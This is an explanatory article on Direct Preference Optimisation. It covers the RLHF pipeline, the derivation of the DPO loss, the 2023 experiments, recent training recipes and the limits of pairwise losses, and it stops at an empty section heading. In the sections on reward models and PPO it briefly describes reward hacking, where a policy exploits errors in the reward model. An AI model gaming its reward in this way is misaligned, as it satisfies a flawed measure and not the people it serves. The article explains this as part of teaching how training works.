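# Direct Preference Optimisation and How It Fails

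## Training a language model on human preferences

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. Adoption was slow for some months, until practitioners found that DPO needs unusually low learning rates, and then it spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Most criticisms of DPO concern something that RLHF does and DPO omits.

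### The probability of a whole response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a complete response y is the product of these, one factor per token, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

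If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log probability −2.4. Realistic responses have far smaller probabilities. At an average of 0.8 per token, a 200-token response has a log probability of about −45, or less than one chance in 10¹⁹, which is why researchers in this field work with logs. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so training that raises some of them must lower others.

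The symbol π stands for *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining on web text produces a model that continues documents. In Lambert's example, such a model may well follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, the negative log probability of each next token, but practitioners usually count only the tokens of the answer.

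The standard example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began by hiring labellers to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these prompts and answers for 16 passes through the data.

Imitation training raises the probability of the answer in the dataset without distinguishing other answers that are nearly as good from those that are terrible. Good demonstrations are also hard to write. People can often tell which of two summaries is better when they could not easily have written either, and Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason the field moved to comparisons.

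### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred over the other. In the textbook procedure, the fine-tuned model generates both responses and a person picks one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having each labeller rank four to nine responses at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. They did this for 33,000 prompts with about 40 contractors and, to save money, assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each.

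The label shows only which of two responses a labeller preferred, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let labellers record how strongly they prefer a response (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training. Labellers also sometimes disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English.

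Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars with a data vendor as one of the smaller ones. Later researchers therefore often take the responses from other models, or have a language model do the labelling.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

To get from choices to something a computer can maximise, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Every response to a prompt has a hidden numerical reward r, and the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards:

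$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. No finite gap gives certainty. The gap is the natural log of the odds, so each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

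(The 73% here and the 73% agreement among OpenAI's labellers are different quantities. Two people who choose independently, each with a 73% chance of picking the better response, agree only 61% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, the agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.)

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt does not change the preferences the formula predicts, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The formula also assumes one reward function for everybody, so it treats disagreement between labellers as noise around a shared scale, whether the cause was carelessness or a real difference in values.

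A *reward model* is a neural network fitted to the preference pairs under this assumption. Developers usually take the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then minimise, over all pairs of a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l,

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where φ stands for the weights of the network. The loss is 0.31 when the network puts the preferred response ahead by 1 and 1.31 when it puts it behind by 1.

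For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters, much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. The pairs from a single ranking were so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element. In cross-validation, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. These accuracies are not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

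The trained network outputs a score for any prompt and response, even when the text is unlike anything in the preference data. Scores for such text may not be sensible.

### Maximising reward without drifting too far

The last stage trains the policy to produce responses that score well. Left unrestrained, this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and a strong optimiser will find the places where it errs. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually the SFT model. The full objective is

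$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the policy and D for the set of prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

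$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not symmetric. The average runs over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is large when the policy often produces something that the reference policy almost never would. The penalty is much smaller when the policy only narrows the range of responses. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability mass, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a penalty of only 0.69 nats.

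The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. Its average reward is 0.5 and its divergence from itself is zero, so the objective is 0.5. Moving to a 90/10 split in favour of the better response raises the average reward to 0.9 and the divergence to 0.37 nats. With β at 0.1, this move raises the objective to 0.86, but with β at 2 it lowers the objective to 0.16, so the original split is better. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses, since maximising reward alone could collapse the policy onto a single high-scoring answer.

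### Proximal policy optimisation and fresh samples

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because generating text involves sampling discrete tokens, which is not differentiable. In 2023 the usual method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. One round of PPO goes roughly as follows.

1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
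2. The reward model scores every response, and the reference policy supplies the log probabilities needed for the KL penalty.
3. A fourth network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the outcome and this prediction is the *advantage*, A.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
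5. After a few such updates (one to four is common) the batch has served its purpose, and the new policy generates another.

PPO limits the size of each update by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With ε at 0.2, a token that has already become 20% more likely gets no further push from that batch. This is a separate restraint from the KL penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the penalty limits how far it ends up from where it began.

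The first step matters most for the comparison with DPO. Throughout this stage, the policy generates new responses, and the reward model scores those instead of the ones that labellers compared. The InstructGPT run used 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. Suppose the policy starts to open its answers with a stock phrase that occurs in no preference pair. The reward model scores the answers that contain the phrase, and the KL penalty lowers their reward if the reference policy rarely used it. A method that trains on a fixed set of pairs computes neither the score nor the penalty for a response outside the set.

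*On-policy data* consists of responses sampled from the model being trained. Lambert points out that researchers working on preference tuning often use the term more loosely, to include responses from a slightly earlier checkpoint or a closely related model.

However, the reward model scores fresh samples without new human judgements, by extrapolating from the same preference pairs, and this extrapolation becomes less reliable as training continues. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert reports, researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. As they optimised a policy against the first reward model, that model's scores kept improving, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains no longer carried over to the second model's scores. Developers can ask labellers to compare responses from the newer policy and then repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues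 did a little of this, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

### Why a simpler method was wanted

RLHF produced output that labellers preferred. They chose the output of the largest InstructGPT model over that of its SFT baseline in 73.4% of comparisons, and they also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

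The reinforcement learning stage used little compute by the standards of a large laboratory. Ouyang and colleagues report that it took 60 petaflop/s-days for their largest model (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning had taken 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning therefore used about twelve times as much compute as fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. A university group that downloads a pretrained model doesn't have to do the pretraining, so for such a group the relevant comparison is with fine-tuning.

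Complexity was probably the greater obstacle. PPO uses four networks, trains two of them at once, and generates text inside the training loop. Rafailov and colleagues described the procedure as complex and often unstable. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) add in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the reinforcement learning stage is prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and to collapse onto a narrow set of answers. Some of these complaints apply more to PPO than to RLHF in general. Liu and colleagues also list later algorithms, such as RLOO and GRPO, that still sample from the policy but don't need a value model. In the spring of 2023, though, most people meant PPO when they said RLHF, and open research groups were struggling to reproduce the leading companies' results with it.

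DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL-penalised objective. It replaces the separate reward model, the value model and the sampling loop with a single classification loss on the pairs.

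## How the DPO loss is derived and what one update does

Researchers knew the exact solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective before DPO existed, but they could not use it directly because evaluating it requires a sum over every possible response to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this sum cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as they are in preference data.

### The best policy for a given reward

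Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. Writing out the KL divergence as an average over the policy's responses, and dividing the objective by −β, turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Since r/β is the log of exp(r/β), it can join the reference policy in the denominator. The product of π_ref and exp(r/β) is never negative, but its values over all responses do not generally sum to one. Dividing by their sum, which goes by the name of the partition function and the symbol Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

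$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the optimal policy is π\*.

The optimal policy π\* is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. With β at 2, the multipliers are 1.65 and 1, so the optimal split is about 62/38. That split scores 0.56 on the objective, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy and 0.16 for a 90/10 split. With β at 0.1, the better response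 has a multiplier of about 22,000, and the optimal policy almost never produces the other one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

The formula is impractical to evaluate because Z(x) has a term for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 200 tokens alone. PPO instead moves the policy towards higher reward in small steps, which does not require evaluating the formula.

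### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logs of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

If a policy is optimal for some reward, this equation recovers the reward from the policy, apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the reward of y_l from that of y_w removes β log Z(x), and the predicted probability that a person prefers y_w is

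$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

A language model can compute the probability of a given response in one pass over the text, so we can evaluate the right-hand side without summing over all responses.

The policy π\* is still unknown, since it is the optimal policy for whatever reward lies behind the labels. DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and adjusts the weights θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each response then has an *implicit reward*,

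$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the *margin* m of a preference pair is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The predicted probability of the observed label is σ(m), so ordinary maximum likelihood gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

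where D now stands for the set of preference pairs. This is the loss of an RLHF reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. The loss contains no explicit KL term. The penalty on divergence enters only through β and the reference probabilities in the implicit reward.

### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one that can be written in the form DPO uses, a scaled log-ratio of two policies. They count two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Such a difference changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. For example, if every response to a prompt gains 5 in reward, exp(5/β) multiplies both the numerator of each response's probability under the optimal policy and the normaliser Z(x), so it cancels.

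Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. The proof starts with any reward r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to r, and by the equation above it equals β log(π\*/π_ref). In the two-response example with β at 2, the subtraction turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 0.44 and −0.56, which keeps the gap at 1. Each class has exactly one reward of this form, since two different policies that both sum to one cannot differ only by a constant factor for each prompt. This result explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

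The theorem is about all probability distributions over responses. We also need assumptions about the labels, the network and the data to conclude that minimising the loss on a real dataset yields the optimal RLHF policy.

The derivation assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function behind all of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the formula for the margin follows from the KL-penalised objective alone, without this assumption, so one can combine the formula with a different model of choice. Rafailov and colleagues themselves give a version for rankings of more than two responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of the remainder, and so on.

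The equivalence with RLHF can fail if the network cannot represent π\*. The minimisation above ran over every possible distribution, but a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some of them.

The dataset has to be large enough to reveal the preference probabilities. If a fraction γ of people prefer y_w to y_l, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

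Chen and colleagues use this equation to analyse ties. It also implies that a small β strongly amplifies a mild preference. With β at 0.1, a 60% preference multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by 58, and a 73% preference multiplies them by more than 20,000. In a typical dataset, though, each pair has only one label, so its observed preference frequency is 100% and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The network can learn a figure such as 60% only because it tends to treat similar pairs alike, and training for too long weakens this tendency.

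When people are evenly split, γ is 0.5 and the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses. To test how near-ties affect training, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each source sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and paired the two with the closest scores to make a near-tie, labelling the slightly better one as preferred. They then ran DPO on the clear pairs alone and on both kinds together, and did the same for summarisation. In every task, clear pairs alone produced the best policy. Adding near-ties reduced quality and kept the policy closer to the reference policy, as the equation suggests. The developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 drop similar responses when they build their DPO data. When Chen and colleagues replaced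 Bradley–Terry with models that give ties their own probability, they could include the near-ties without losing quality.

### What one update does

An update begins with a batch of preference pairs. For each pair, the policy and the reference policy each supply two log probabilities, one for the preferred response and one for the dispreferred response. Because the reference policy never changes, a developer can compute its values once, before training starts. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind, which needs no separate reference model in memory during training. The four numbers give the margin and the loss, and the gradient of the loss is

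$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient descent moves against this direction, so each pair pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred response down. The push is weighted by σ(−m), the probability of the opposite label under the implicit rewards. This weight is near 0 for pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin and near 1 for pairs that it orders incorrectly by a wide margin.

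The values below use β = 0.1, the original paper's default. A log-ratio here is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's.

| Log-ratio of preferred response | Log-ratio of dispreferred response | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −2 | +1 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| +11 | −11 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.100 |

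Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so every log-ratio is 0 and every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 (ln 2) and a weight of 0.5. Suppose that after some updates the preferred response has a log-ratio of +1, which makes it 2.7 times as likely as it was, and the dispreferred response has a log-ratio of −2, which makes it about a seventh as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, the loss is 0.554 and the weight is 0.426.

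The odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 20, yet the pair's weight in the gradient is almost as large as it was at the start. With β this small, the weight falls to 0.1 only when the two log-ratios are about 22 apart, which means the odds have changed by a factor of several billion. Two responses of 200 tokens each reach that gap if the probability of each token rises by about 6% in the preferred response and falls by about 5% in the dispreferred one.

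The DPO update gives every token in a pair the same weight. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the update pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response, including any that contain a mistake, and pushes down the probability of every token in the dispreferred one. If both responses open with the same words, the two pushes on those words cancel exactly. PPO, by contrast, gives each token its own advantage.

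Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO without the weighting factor can make the language model degenerate. This isn't surprising, because a log probability can fall without limit, and an unweighted loss would keep lowering the dispreferred response's log probability just as strongly after the policy had learned the preference.

The gradient also has a factor of β in front, which complicates the usual account of β as a control on how far the policy may move. In theory a smaller β permits a larger departure from the reference policy, but it also makes each gradient smaller. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that with a very small β the gradients stay weak and the policy remains near the reference policy, the opposite of what the theory predicts for the optimum. Adam and similar optimisers probably offset part of this effect, because they rescale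 gradients by their recent size. The factor of β also makes the loss hard to interpret. A loss of 0.554 corresponds to a margin of 0.3, which can mean log-ratios that differ by 3 with β at 0.1 or by 0.3 with β at 1. The same paper reports runs with matching losses whose KL divergences differed several-fold. It proposes rescaling the loss, which leaves the optimum unchanged for any positive β but removes the direct effect of β on the size of the updates.

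### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. The most controlled one used IMDb film reviews. The policy was given the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure the KL-penalised objective exactly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to order the two continuations in each of the six possible pairs per opening.

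They then carried out 22 training runs across several methods, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and with four different KL targets for PPO. Every 100 training steps, they recorded the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had access to the classifier itself. That version had no reward-model errors, so its lower reward must come from the optimisation or the tuning. The result is good evidence that DPO optimises the objective well when the preference data are plentiful, free of human noise and sampled from the policy's own starting point, but few practical datasets meet these conditions.

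The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts, human preferences from an earlier OpenAI project, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and was the largest model in the study. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less.

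People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It favoured DPO's summaries in only 47% of cases when asked which summary better covered the important points, and in 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The paper uses the second prompt for its main results because it agreed better with people overall, and because under the first one GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A change of prompt can produce a gap as large as the four points between 61% and 57%.

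The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations collected by Anthropic and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8B. An unknown model had written the responses, so there was no matching SFT model, and Pythia fine-tuned on the preferred responses served as the reference policy instead. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose outputs beat the dataset's own preferred responses. It also did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 responses. This task has no real comparison with PPO, because a publicly available PPO model could not be made to outperform the base model. The best-of-128 method served as a rough substitute.

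The DPO and PPO summarisation policies were tested on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training, to see whether they would transfer. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 at temperature 0 and 0.31 at temperature 0.25, compared with 0.26 and 0.23 for PPO. PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, so DPO did better with less data. Both policies still lost most of their comparisons, and one change of domain is a narrow test of generalisation.

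The DPO paper described that evidence as initial. It left open how DPO generalises out of distribution compared with an explicit reward model, and whether a slight late decline in the dialogue win rate was due to over-optimisation. Over-optimisation occurs when further training on the preference objective makes the output worse.

### DPO in the training recipes of 2025 and 2026

DPO remains in use, though often in a modified form. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key methods in modern post-training. But *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that most recent work on "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had left out preference tuning. It names SmolLM3 as an exception.

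Olmo 3's is one of several published recipes that include a DPO stage. Others appear in *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral AI; *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles text and images; *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a Swiss family of open models; and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese one. These examples cannot show how common DPO is among companies that keep their recipes private.

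| Recipe | Place of DPO in post-training | Preference pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* (Think) | After SFT, before reinforcement learning | Fixed: a large model's answers over a small model's | Length-normalised, β = 5 |
| *Ministral 3* | After SFT; after reinforcement learning in the reasoning models | Fresh samples, ranked by a reward model | Soft labels, rescaled β |
| *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* | An additional alignment step | Fresh samples, scored by a reward model | Soft labels |
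| *Apertus 1.5* (70B) | After reinforcement learning, in two stages | Fixed, from 24 other models; then fresh samples | Length-normalised, β = 25; then DPO loss with β = 0.1 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | After SFT | Fixed | Standard |

Length normalisation divides the log-ratio of each response by its number of tokens, |y|, so that the margin becomes

$$m=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

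Without dividing by response length, a long response can dominate the margin through tiny changes in the probabilities of many tokens. The division also explains why β looks so large in these recipes. For a 200-token response, a β of 5 has the effect of 0.025 in the standard loss, and a β of 25 has the effect of 0.125. The exact derivation no longer holds, because the division amounts to using a smaller β for longer responses.

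Soft labels replace the verdict that one response won with a reward model's estimate p of the probability that it would win. The usual way to write such a loss is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest where σ(m) equals p. A pair with p = 0.73 therefore has a target margin of about 1, whereas the standard loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Ministral 3* also describes adjusting the reward model's temperature to better calibrate its probabilities.

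In online DPO, the policy generates new responses during training, a reward model or another language model judges them, and the DPO loss is applied to the resulting pairs. This brings back the sampling loop and the external judge that the original method removed. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, the developers used 128 computing nodes for training and 16 for the judge, and the run finished in under 12 hours. Online DPO alone had produced short, brittle responses in this model, so they trained it on fixed pairs first. The 8-billion-parameter model needed only the online stage.

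*Apertus 1.5* compares DPO on fixed pairs with online DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the model scored 80.2 before preference training, 80.0 after DPO on fixed pairs and 86.1 after online DPO. Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers scored 85.8. On Multi-IF, which extends the test to several turns and languages, fixed pairs raised the score from 74.0 to 77.2, and online DPO raised it to 81.4. The difference may not be due to fresh samples alone, because the judge of the fixed pairs scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, while a different judge scored the online samples for helpfulness only.

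Training on fresh samples can also target faults that only the current policy has. Some of Mistral's models fell into endless loops, and *Ministral 3* describes a rule that any looping response automatically loses its comparison. A fixed dataset from other models might contain no looping responses.

The Olmo developers kept a fixed dataset but assigned preferences without judging individual pairs. For the thinking model, they paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers to the same prompts from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers lowered an average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. *Olmo 3* attributes the gain to the contrast in quality, since the preferred answers were no longer good enough to imitate. These labels are not samples of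 human choices under a Bradley–Terry model, so the derivation gives little reason to expect the result, and the case for using DPO here as a contrastive training loss is empirical.

The developers also tested whether DPO still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. Each figure comes from a single run. Although DPO alone raised the average, it lowered the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning afterwards raised that score to 82.3.

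## What a loss built on sampled pairs leaves undetermined

A dataset of N preference pairs enters the DPO loss as N numbers, one for each pair:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss is the average of −log σ(βΔ) over the N sampled pairs. The reference term is fixed, so the policy affects the loss only through the ratio of its two probabilities within each pair. Two policies with the same N ratios have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

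Information is also lost earlier if a program builds the pairs from a judge's scores. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) proves that when the program uses only the ranking of the scores, the scoring rule affects the DPO objective and its gradient only through the resulting pairs. Scoring two responses 9 and 8 out of 10 therefore gives the same training signal as scoring them 9 and 1.

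Critics who object that DPO neglects global information usually have this property in mind, but they disagree about which information is missing.

### Three meanings of "global information"

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* that the loss constrains only the gap between the preferred and dispreferred response. It leaves out other responses to the same prompt, even if several are about equally good.

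Other objections concern prompts outside the dataset, including those in other languages. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that both SFT and DPO train the model "solely relying on the sample pair", which could worsen its performance in languages it already handles well.

Global information can also mean how preferences vary across people. Suppose 60% of the labels favour A over B. Everyone might have a 60% chance of picking A, or 60% of people might always pick A while the rest always pick B. If each label comes from a different person, both populations produce the same label frequencies, so the loss has the same minimum for both.

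RLHF addresses some of these gaps. Its reinforcement learning stage scores new responses, so it uses information about responses outside the pairs. It can also train on prompts that have no labels, whereas the DPO loss has no term for a prompt without a pair. But RLHF handles disagreement between people no better than DPO, because its reward model is usually trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same pooled labels.

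### Four responses and one comparison

A small example shows how much one comparison leaves open. A prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and the dataset contains a single pair in which A beats B. With β at 0.1:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.10 |
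| Policy 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.640 | 1.55 |

Policies 1 and 2 both make A three times as likely as B. The reference policy makes them equally likely, so Δ is ln 3, or 1.10, and the margin is 0.11 in both cases. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that has shifted some probability from B to A and one that answers D 82% of the time.

Nothing in the data shows that Policy 2 is wrong. Each policy is the exact RLHF optimum for some reward function, by Theorem 1 of the DPO paper. Policy 2 is optimal if D's reward is 0.40 higher than A's, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people prefer D to A 60% of the time. Policy 1 is optimal if they prefer A to D 51% of the time. Nobody has compared A with D, so the label is consistent with either policy.

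The gap in the data is much wider with real responses. In the example, A and B start with 80% of the probability, but any one realistic response has a tiny probability, so almost everything a language model might write is missing from the data, as C and D are.

### Likelihood underdetermination

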